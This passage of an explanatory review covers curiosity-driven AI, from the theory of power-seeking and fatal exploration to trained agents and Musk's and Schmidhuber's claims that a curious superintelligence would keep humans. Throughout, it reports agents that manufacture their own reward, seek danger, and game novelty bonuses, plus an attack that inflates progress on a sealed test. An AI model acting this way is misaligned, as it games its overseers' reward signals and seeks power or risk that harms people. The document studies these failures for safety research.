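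The paper's example is more persuasive than its equations. In it, an agent chooses between two regions that currently give the same reward, but one offers more actions and more to discover. The agent prefers that region because it may find better strategies there. This is a good reason to seek control, but an instrumental one, of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom had already described. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that this reason applies even to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

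### Exploration that ends in disaster

An agent with no interest in power can still do damage by trying things out. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning doesn't account for this because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake reversible. Richens and colleagues made this assumption in their proof about world models.

Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption and asked what happens to agents that are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in any computable environment their expected reward eventually approaches the best they could achieve from their current position. This is a modest standard, because an agent that can no longer escape a bad situation still meets it by doing as well as possible there.

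They proved that for any event E, with probability 1, either E happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. A weaker form of optimality, which concerns only average performance, gives a slightly weaker result.

The proof relies on environments with rewards the agent hasn't yet discovered. Suppose an agent has put its hand in a fire ten times and been burned each time. There is a computable world exactly like its own, except that the eleventh attempt brings the highest possible reward for ever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this world out, and an agent that must do well in every computable world can't ignore it. After the eleventh attempt, the same argument applies to the twelfth, so the agent must keep trying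 everything. If each attempt carries at least a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is less than one in 20,000.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the true environment must not allow the agent to obtain nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found a way to do so could stop exploring. Second, for the agent to be destroyed rather than incapacitated, recognisable opportunities for destruction must keep recurring, each with at least some fixed chance of success. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents they know of are destroyed or incapacitated even without the first condition. The theorem does not specify when this will happen.

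Its generality is the most worrying part, because E can be any event that would show up in the agent's history, such as a fire in a neighbour's house. An agent that explores this thoroughly will eventually cause every accident that stays within its reach, whether or not it harms the agent.

These agents seek external reward, so the theorem doesn't directly cover an agent that wants only knowledge. Such an agent would avoid an action it expected to be fatal, because death would end its learning. But it has less reason than a reward-seeker to ignore an unlikely possibility. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one button always gives a reward of ½, while another gives 0 until some unknown moment, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, the second button is worth trying. If it still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is about 1 in 103, and an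 agent with the example's discount rate does better by never pressing it again. An information-seeking agent learns nothing from the first button, so it would keep pressing the second. If each press also put a bystander at slight risk, the agent's goal would give it no reason to stop.

Cohen or one of his two coauthors recalls a human version of this. As a child, he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

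### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. It either takes the action it expects to bring the most reward or lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose. The chance that it hands over control is, in a slightly simplified form,

β = Σ_m 1/(m(m+1)) · min(1, ηV_m/m)

where V_m is the information it expects to gain from m steps under the mentor's control and η is a constant. One-step periods have a weight of a half, two-step periods a sixth and three-step periods a twelfth, and all the weights add up to 1. Mentee thus uses curiosity to decide when to ask for help.

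Mentee has only finite information to gain, so the chance that it hands control to the mentor falls towards zero. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, provided that rewards far enough in the future count for almost nothing. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, about a fifth of the squares held traps that deducted 30 points a step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and handed over control in about 7 per cent of steps.

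Safe exploration requires a trustworthy mentor, and it doesn't make the agent safe in other ways. The agent, Mentee, may still end up in a disaster while pursuing reward because it has learned the wrong lesson from the mentor's demonstrations.

### Understanding without a drive to act

Another response is to build a machine that understands the world but has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a machine, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an agent must have intelligence, a goal and the means to act to be dangerous, and that removing any one of these would prevent most loss of control. Scientist AI is designed to have no goal and very limited means to act.

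Scientist AI consists of a world model that generates theories to explain a fixed set of data, and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities averaged over those theories. It keeps no memory between questions. It also treats "someone wrote X" as a fact to explain and the truth of X as a separate question, so it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims.

Scientist AI separates curiosity from prediction. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that a machine that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might change the world to make it easier to predict. Scientist AI instead adjusts only its own parameters to fit data it can't influence. It still uses information gain to propose experiments, but humans decide whether to carry them out, after a second check for danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that even here the system might try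 to tamper with the sources of its information, and they propose to exclude such tampering from the experiments it may consider.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the idea into a formal argument. Training must never favour a predictor because of what its answers bring about after release. They then show that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

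where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody can compute either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes, but they have not proved this for any particular danger. The argument also excludes deliberate misuse and larger systems that use the predictor to act.

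*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique posted online, raises the objection most relevant to curiosity. A machine often can't tell cause from correlation by observation alone, so one that never acts may fail to learn how the world works. In an example from *Math for AI safety*, smoke is evidence of fire, but switching on a smoke machine doesn't make a fire more likely. A commenter replied that other clues help, since causes generally come before their effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that a machine limited to such clues would only index what humans already know. But Scientist AI would also learn from experiments that people run for it, which separate cause from correlation. Relying on people to run experiments is slower, and the critic expects Scientist AI's builders to fall behind laboratories that let their machines explore.

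The same critic points out that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it. On LessWrong's page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, another reader doubts that a powerful predictor would remain ignorant of itself, and thinks errors in its world model could produce something like persistent goals. The separation between predicting and acting may not last. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio helps to lead, describes current research on extensions that can take actions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio believes these extensions can keep the safety guarantees.

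### Short horizons, bounded rewards and limited means

The case for power-seeking weakens considerably if the agent doesn't look far ahead, like the robot that kept its old battery. With a discount of 1 per cent per step and one step per second, a bit learned an hour from now is worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of a bit learned now, so the agent has no reason to spend that hour building a better sensor. But discounting only rules out projects whose benefits come slowly. Bostrom shows that it need not stop a long expansion, because it discounts what each later step requires as well as what it yields. And as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes, much research aims to enable AI systems to plan further ahead, since this lets them take over more human work.

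A limit on total reward helps only if the agent can get near it. An agent that had 10¹⁵ bits to learn and could learn 100,000 bits a second would need more than 300 years to finish, and for most of that time it would behave much like an agent that could keep learning forever. Designers would need to set the limit low and penalize further effort.

Limited means are the most common restraint on real machines. An agent that can't easily acquire resources may do better by using what it has, and Bostrom grants that rivals of similar strength can make expansion not worthwhile. But these restraints depend on the agent's situation, which can change. A curious machine that relies on its owners' laboratory for data has good reason to cooperate with them, but it loses that reason once it can build a better laboratory without them.

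## What curiosity rewards did in trained networks, 2017 to 2026

Most predictions about curious machines came from formulas, thought experiments and very small test worlds. From 2017 on, researchers used curiosity rewards to train larger neural networks, first to play video games and later as language models. Their results test some of those predictions, including that rewarding prediction error leads agents into the noise trap and that a curious agent protects itself even without a reward for surviving.

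### Predicting only what the agent can affect

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem with rewarding an agent for errors in predicting pixels. The agent stays curious about unpredictable details, such as leaves moving in a breeze, because it never learns to predict them. Pathak and colleagues knew of Schmidhuber's remedy, a reward for learning progress, but saw no feasible way to compute it. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent had to predict.

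1. One network reduces each image to 288 numbers, its features.
2. A second network takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts both networks to improve the guess, so the features come to record what the agent's actions change.
3. The world model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.
4. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, multiplied by a constant.

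Leaves don't help the second network guess the action, so they should drop out of the features and produce no reward.

The first test was a nine-room maze in the video game Doom, where the only external reward was 1 point for finding a vest. An agent without curiosity never learned to reach the vest when it started in a room 270 steps away by the best route. The curious agent learned to reach it every time, and a rival method based on information gain averaged 46 per cent. When white noise filled 40 per cent of the image, the curious agent still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels performed poorly.

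In Super Mario Bros. the agent received no external reward and still crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level. It got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 97 after more training there with curiosity as its only reward. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a hard spot and could already predict everything before it, so its reward fell almost to zero and no longer reinforced its skills, which decayed. They compare this to boredom. A learner that runs out of reward may therefore become unreliable rather than simply stop.

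### Fifty-four environments and a television

A year later, Pathak and researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere ran a much larger test. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments by rewarding prediction error, mostly with no external reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two versions of a maze.

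With Pathak's features, the curious agent scored higher than a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. This is a weak test, and curious agents did worse than random ones in a few games, such as Ice Hockey. The results were more impressive in Super Mario Bros., where the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses when trained on 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator broke.

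Burda and colleagues suspect that these scores are partly due to how games are designed. In Breakout, destroying a brick earns points and also leaves a more complicated pattern, so novelty and score rise together. Designers guide human players through a game by showing them new things, and this guides a curious agent too. Few places outside games are designed this way, so these scores are little evidence of whether curiosity would lead a machine to do useful work elsewhere.

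The maze had nine rooms, with an external reward only at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found it, and curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training, agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The simplest argument predicts that an agent would never leave the screen, so the television's effect was weaker than predicted.

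Pathak's features had filtered out white noise but did not protect the agent from the television, probably because the agent controlled it. A sudden change of channel reveals which action the agent took, so the features encode that change. Burda and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress. The encryption box of 2009 relies on the same weakness but uses far more sophisticated equipment.

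### Staying alive and staying near danger

Pathak's agent learned to dodge and kill enemies in Super Mario Bros., although it received no direct reward for either. A player that dies early sees only a small part of the game, so the agent had to get past enemies to reach new scenery.

Burda and colleagues tested this more carefully by removing the end-of-game signal that many game-playing programs receive. Because no more reward can come after that signal, it alone can teach a program to stay alive. Without it, death was "just another transition" to the agents, worth avoiding only if what followed was dull. They still avoided dying, because a restart took them back to the opening scene, which they could already predict.

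This supports the theoretical case that curiosity gives an agent a reason to preserve itself, but the same reward would have favoured dying if each death had dropped the agent into an unfamiliar level.

A second 2018 study, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues), used a different reward. One network has random weights that never change. Another learns to reproduce the first network's output for every image the agent sees, and its error is the intrinsic reward. The error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar. Because the target is a fixed function of the current image, the agent doesn't have to predict chance events. The table compares this reward with two alternatives in games where points are rare. All three agents also received the games' points as external reward.

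| Game | Random-network bonus | Bonus for errors about the next step | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The 400-point score in Montezuma's Revenge is an example of the noise trap in an ordinary game. The simulator was set to repeat the agent's previous action at random times. An agent at the border between two rooms could not predict which room it would be in next, so it went back and forth between them.

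The random-network agent developed a stranger habit, which Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the novelty reward stays high because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past. Near misses are also rare in a well-run factory, so a robot with this reward might seek them out.

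How much risk such an agent takes also depends on whether designers treat a game over as the end of all future intrinsic reward. If they do, the agent becomes very cautious. Burda and colleagues let intrinsic reward continue into the next game, so an agent that died lost only the time needed to play back to the same place. Their agents then explored more rooms. They did not do the same for the game's points, because an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. A robot trained in a simulator where it can restart without penalty would learn to underestimate the harm of destroying itself or anything else that it can break only once.

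With curiosity as their only reward, agents in four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700 in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human average. They did not keep scoring that high, because they had no reason to repeat an achievement once it was familiar.

### Learning progress in trained networks

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built what Pathak and colleagues had thought infeasible, a reward for learning progress that works on images. Their design resembles Schmidhuber's confidence network of 1991. An extra network learns how large the error of the world model's previous version tended to be in each situation. The reward is

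r = (expected log error of the previous version) − (log error of the current version)

If the typical error in a room falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because of the logarithm, a further fall from 0.4 to 0.2 earns another 0.69, so the agent keeps earning the same reward each time it halves its error. For white noise, the two terms are equal on average, so the reward averages zero.

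Hou and colleagues tested several rewards in a simulation of a car in a valley. In one version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
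| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random-network bonus | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error with Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

These results support Schmidhuber's 1991 prediction. When the agent could produce noise at will, exploration fell sharply under the prediction-error reward and least under the learning-progress reward. Without noise, however, the agent explored more slowly with learning progress than with two simpler rewards. With noise, the lead of learning progress over disagreement was smaller than the variation between runs. In Atari games, Hou and colleagues report the best score in four of six tests, and their agent began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for an agent using the random-network bonus.

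The agent still measures its progress on data it chose itself. The method removes the reward for noise but does not stop the agent from producing easy new patterns to learn.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. A model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Models often settle too early on a few familiar approaches, so some researchers add a reward for unusual ones.

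Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, measure how improbable the model found its own answer:

B = −(1/T) · Σ log p(word t | problem and earlier words)

where T is the number of words or word pieces. This is similar to prediction error, except that the model is surprised by its own writing and not by an outside world. They combine it with the checker's reward r as

total = r + ω · min( |r|/κ, αB )

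The constant α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of the checker's reward, and ω is a weight that falls during training. If κ is 4 and ω is 1, a correct answer worth 1 can receive at most 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 can receive at most −0.75. Dai and colleagues added the cap because a model might otherwise write improbable nonsense to collect the bonus.

The bonus raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. Scores on each of two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose by about 2.5 points. These gains depended on later removing the bonus.

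| Bonus during training | Average score | AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 41.9% |
| Constant throughout | 48.2 | 39.0% |
| Gradual linear decline | 48.7 | 40.4% |
| Strong at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 | 48.5% |

A permanent bonus gave no average gain, and the model's behaviour never stabilized. For these models, curiosity was useful as a temporary aid to a task that someone else had set.

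Dai and colleagues also found that during ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the bonus, it remained less confident in its wrong answers, because the formula gives a confident mistake a smaller bonus, and so a lower total, than a hesitant one. This difference would help people who rely on a model's confidence to decide what to check.

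The television problem also occurs in language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text, since each word is surprising. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty so that a few extremely improbable words cannot dominate the reward. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) first calculates how well each answer did compared with the others, then adds the exploration bonus, so that the bonus cannot distort the comparison. Both methods keep curiosity secondary to another reward.

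### Forecasting where progress will come from

All these rewards measure progress after the agent has made it, whereas Herrmann and Schmidhuber want to forecast it. A system could in principle learn to forecast progress from experience, but the two researchers list several obstacles. What interests the system changes as it learns, a single example to learn from may require a full training run, and it is hard to tell which of many pieces of data caused an improvement.

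Their theorems replace this learned forecast with a rule based on how recently progress occurred. How much another discovery would shorten the description depends on where the data come from. Suppose the best description found so far takes 200 bits, and the search has covered models of up to 100 bits. If the data are random strings, another improvement, if one is found, will save only about 2 bits on average, but if the data are the outputs of random programs, the expected length falls to about 150 bits. An agent that assumes its world was generated by simple rules therefore has much more reason to keep looking.

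To test this on real computers, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. The systems had about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs. In all three, the average remaining progress vanished as the time since the last improvement grew. For data from fast programs, the prospects for further progress were better than expected from the theory. These results were statistics about lists of programs, and no agent used the rule to decide what to learn.

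They suspect that the rule underestimates some subjects. Weather, living things and some artificial systems, such as the Game of Life, seem to contain regularities at many levels, where each discovery exposes new puzzles. For these subjects, a long record of progress may be a better guide than the date of the last success. If they are right, nature could occupy a curious machine for a very long time, but so could a program it runs for itself.

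### Scoring progress on a sealed test

The remotely controlled television, the incoherent text and the encryption box all let an agent manufacture its own reward. Mittal and Gupta respond by keeping the data that determine an agent's reward separate from the data it learns from.

1. Before training, the designers collect test examples of the tasks they care about. The learner never trains on them and cannot change them.
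2. A scheduler picks one of the available sources of training data.
3. The model trains on fresh examples from that source.
4. A program measures the model's average error on the sealed test before and after this training. The reward is the old error minus the new one, even when the result is negative.
5. The scheduler makes that source more or less likely in future, depending on the reward. It still picks sources at random some of the time, so that it notices when a neglected one becomes useful.

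Step 4 counts losses so that a model cannot gain reward by forgetting and relearning. Mittal and Gupta tested this by switching a model back and forth between two states. The signed rewards added up to −0.07, which was the real change, while a reward that ignored losses added up to 1.42.

The method also limits the reward from noise, even if some noise gets into the test. Suppose each square of a grid takes one of ten colours at random. The best possible model gives each colour a probability of one tenth, for an average error of ln 10, or about 2.3. A model whose error starts at 3.0 can therefore get a total reward of at most 0.7, by learning that the colours are equally likely.

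Luck on a finite test can add at most 2Δ to the total reward, where Δ is the largest gap between test score and true score among the models the learner could reach. The margin doesn't grow with the length of training, because the scores in between cancel and only the first and last can mislead. For N possible models and n test items, with probability 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R · √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

where R is the largest possible error on one item, about 4.6 in these experiments. With a million possible models, 512 items and 95 per cent confidence, the margin 2Δ is about 1.2. It takes a hundred times as many items to cut it to 0.12.

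A large neural network can take far more than a million forms, and the guarantee is useless if the network can memorise the test. Mittal and Gupta showed this by training a model directly on 24 test items. Its apparent progress was 2.39, but its error on new items rose by 1.50.

The attacker saw only the scores but gained 3.24 in false progress by querying a 200-item test 8,000 times. This was about twice the permitted margin of 1.64. The false gain fell to 1.37 when the program used a new random selection of items for each score, and to zero when it rounded the scores, published only clear improvements or released a single score. Larger tests also helped, and the attack failed in every run when the test had 3,200 items or more.

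Avoiding noise was not enough to ensure good learning. On the grid puzzles, a version of Pathak's reward spent 17.9 per cent of its training on noise, less than the sealed-test reward did, yet its accuracy was four percentage points lower. Even a scheduler that knew in advance which sources were pure noise did only 1.5 points better than random choice, and the sealed test achieved most of that gain.

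Building the encryption box would earn nothing on such a test. But the proof assumes that the learner cannot reach the test or the program that computes the score. The model in the experiments could not reach the test or the scoring program, and could learn only from 32 sources of puzzles and noise.

### From game players to more capable agents

Failures in weak agents are better evidence about strong agents than successes are. In their first study, Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the noise trap in any of their games and had to build a maze to demonstrate it. Two months later they found it in Montezuma's Revenge. Good behaviour in a game with a handful of buttons is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a laboratory or on the internet. The noise trap may matter less for stronger agents, because their designers can choose a better reward, but the underlying weakness,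 that an agent can create what it finds rewarding, gets worse as the agent's abilities grow.

There is some evidence of self-preservation, but it is narrow. The game-playing agents learned over millions of steps that certain moves led to more reward. Nothing shows that they understood death or would have planned to prevent it, and none of them had an off switch to protect. They were also poor at saving resources. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must keep two of its four keys for the last two doors, but the random-network agent almost always used them on doors that were easier to find. It discounted intrinsic reward by 1 per cent per step, so a discovery 100 steps away counted for only 37 per cent of its value. Results from these agents neither confirm nor refute the claim that a curious machine with a long horizon would gather power.

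Language models are much more like a general intelligence than game-playing networks are, but curiosity has had a much smaller role in them. Dai and colleagues used a capped curiosity bonus that disappeared before training ended. Such a bonus changes which answers a model tends to give, but the finished model may not value novelty at all. Likewise, a game-playing network trained with a curiosity reward may only have acquired habits that earned the reward during training. A more direct test would give a capable agent a lasting curiosity reward, a long horizon, the means to make its own data and a working off switch, inside a simulation it could not leave.

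## The claim that a curious AI would find humans worth keeping

No experiment shows how a curious machine far more capable than people would treat them, so predictions must rely on theory or analogy. Schmidhuber and the entrepreneur Elon Musk are the best-known people to predict that humans have little to fear from such a machine's curiosity. Both start from the idea that humans are interesting. Musk's argument depends on the machine staying interested in humans, whereas Schmidhuber expects its interest to fade and thinks people will be safe anyway.

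### Schmidhuber on fascination and distance

In *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Schmidhuber calls attempts to ensure provably friendly AI "doomed" and grants that the tasks machines set themselves "may sometimes conflict with goals of humans". Even the proofs in his own Gödel machine protect people only if its utility function does. If he is right, people's safety depends on the goals the machines turn out to have.

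In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they do not understand life and civilisation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says they will want to understand their own origins completely and will then lose interest, as anybody does in things they understand. After that, he expects other AIs to be their most interesting sources of information. He imagines self-replicating robot factories and trillions of different kinds of AI competing with one another.

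The loss of interest follows from his own theory, in which something is interesting only while the observer's description of it keeps getting shorter. A machine's fascination with people therefore protects them only while it is still learning about them. A more capable machine could do more harm, and it would also learn faster, so its fascination would protect people for less time. One that worked a thousand times as fast as human scientists would do a thousand years of research in biology and history in a year.

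After that, Schmidhuber expects AIs' indifference to protect people. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, as frogs are in frogs and politicians in politicians. He adds that people do not kill ants just because ants are less intelligent, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. He told The Hindu that you should fear others when you share a goal with them and have to fight for it. In his view, AIs would have little reason to fight people, because space has a billion times more sunlight than Earth and AIs would emigrate there.

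In the same interview, however, he concedes that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they did not know existed. Indifference was enough to cause those extinctions. He also expects AIs to expand to wherever there are resources, a goal they share with people. Sunlight in space might eventually ease the competition, but the first robot factories would probably stand on Earth and use the same land, metals and electricity as people.

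Schmidhuber uses ants again to explain how a machine could learn ethics. Parents let children be curious and explore, he says, but punish them for burning ants with a lens. In this example the child's curiosity harms the ants, and an external penalty protects them. He adds that nobody can prove that children will always do the right thing, especially if they are smarter than their parents.

His views may now influence what Sakana AI builds. He joined the company in September 2026 and will help guide a laboratory there that aims for a compounding cycle of discoveries about machine intelligence. The company wants world models that simulate the physical consequences of an action before a machine takes it. Such models could prevent accidents, but they could also reduce a curious machine's need for the real world they simulate.

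### Musk's argument from interestingness

Musk presented his plan for his new company, xAI, in a talk on Twitter in July 2023. He said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*). His reason was that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people.

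In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes two further reasons Musk gave for preferring curiosity to programmed morality. The first was that "you have to ask whose morality". The second was his fear that a machine taught to be good could easily flip into the opposite, which is known as the Waluigi effect. Alexander saw little evidence for this effect, and wrote that if it were real, a curious machine could also flip into one that preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

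In February 2026 Musk gave a longer version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, which requires curiosity and also requires existing.
2. A machine with this mission would therefore want intelligence to last longer, spread further and take more forms.
3. Because it would be curious about everything, it would also want to see what becomes of humanity, and so would want humanity to continue.

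The second step resembles the reasoning about survival and resources that Omohundro and Bostrom presented as a danger, but Musk considers it an advantage. This step requires only that some intelligence survives, so any protection for people in particular has to come from the third step.

Patel questioned that step, saying that humans may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than something the machine could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots, all identical, and that the machine would lose the information associated with humanity. He was not certain that Grok, xAI's language model, would reason this way, and called these outcomes "only probabilities". He also said he would remind it to expand human consciousness. A machine whose curiosity already favoured humans would not need that reminder, which is a goal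 about people added from outside.

Musk doesn't expect people to stay in control. When Patel pointed out that humans study the universe without expanding the territory of chimpanzees, Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), he again calls truth-seeking and curiosity the most important things for AI safety. He finds it as hard to imagine humans in charge of a far more intelligent AI as chimpanzees in charge of humans. When the interviewer reminds him that he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, he says that the risk is not zero, but that his philosophy is now to "enjoy the ride".

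He returned to the comparison in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said AI may have little interest in controlling people, just as people do not usually interfere with chimpanzees in a forest. In a longer Chinese version, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he describes human civilisation as a valuable sample for a curious machine and says a humanity living on several planets would offer far more information than a dead universe.

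The chimpanzee comparison is less comforting than Musk suggests. Chimpanzees are endangered, and people used them in medical experiments for decades. The people who protect chimpanzees also tend to care about them for reasons other than curiosity. A machine driven only by curiosity would have no such reasons.

Quotewise's *There are three things that I think are important* reproduces, without a date, another statement by Musk, which adds beauty to truth and curiosity. In his view, truth would keep an AI from going insane, curiosity would make it foster humanity, and a sense of beauty would bring about a great future. He explained the point about truth to Patel with the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The ship's computer must take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know what it is, so it concludes that it must take them there dead. Musk's lesson is that nobody should make an AI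 lie.

Honesty of that kind would remove one source of danger, but it would not make a machine value people. Patel mentioned Soviet and Nazi physicists, who were rigorous about physics and still served their regimes. Musk replied that they could not escape those systems, and that working in such a system doesn't mean believing in it. Even if that is true of all of them, their interest in the truth about nature did not determine how their governments used the results.

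### What xAI's documents disclose about training

The company's model cards, which describe its models and their tests, do not indicate that xAI trained any version of Grok on a curiosity reward. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI first trained the model on publicly available data, third-party data and data xAI generated. It then trained the model further for particular knowledge and skills, followed by training on examples and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, issued under the company's newer name, gives almost the same description.

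Other model cards describe narrower additions to training. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model learned when to refuse requests from demonstrations of appropriate responses. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* mentions extra training on anonymised data from Cursor, a programming tool, to improve coding. All these methods teach a model to do what its developers want.

The phrase "synthetic reward signals" is vague enough to include an intrinsic reward, such as the temporary bonus for unusual answers that Dai and colleagues tested. xAI's silence about curiosity rewards is also weak evidence that it uses none, because the company discloses little about its methods. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scored it zero for explaining how it acquires its data. The documents therefore do not rule out that xAI has used a curiosity reward, but nothing in them suggests that Grok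 runs on one.

The company's safety policy is not built around curiosity either. The framework xAI (2025) published at the end of December 2025 sorts model behaviour into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities that also have harmful uses, such as hacking. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) gives its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", where Musk had said "curious" instead of "helpful" three years earlier.

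Musk himself describes a future training method based on external reward. He told Patel that developers would check a model's designs against the laws of physics, a test nobody can cheat. A model would earn reward if its rocket engine worked, whatever it had learned along the way. Patel objected that a model could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk proposed building better tools to trace a model's mistakes and deceptions to their origin, but did not suggest that curiosity would prevent them.

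The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that xAI's former safety team has left and that Musk says safety is everyone's job there. Whatever effect that policy has, Grok's behaviour so far is poor evidence for or against Musk's theory, because the theory is about a machine with a different motive from Grok's.

### Being interesting and being well treated

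Alexander likes curiosity as a value and agrees that programming one culture's morality into an AI feels "creepy". But he points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious machine might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might find both interesting and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. It might also keep people in tanks and experiment on them.

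Shin made a similar point the day the essay appeared, citing the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer has killed everyone except five people, whom it tortures forever as entertainment. The story is not evidence about real machines, but it shows how an AI could find humans worth keeping, as Musk concludes, and still treat them in a way nobody wants.

A defender of Musk could answer that free people are better subjects because people with money, schools and friends invent new things to do, while people in identical tanks do much the same things every day. Musk told Patel that seeing humanity "grow and prosper" would be much more interesting than eliminating it. This is a fair reply to the tank argument, because a learner gains little from repetitive data.

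The claim that a curious AI would find humans worth keeping does not account for controlled experiments. The most reliable way to learn what poverty does to a town is to make randomly chosen towns poor and compare them with the others. An AI that wanted to understand people would therefore have reason to interfere with them in various ways, some of them harmful. It would forgo only the experiments that used more resources than the knowledge was worth.

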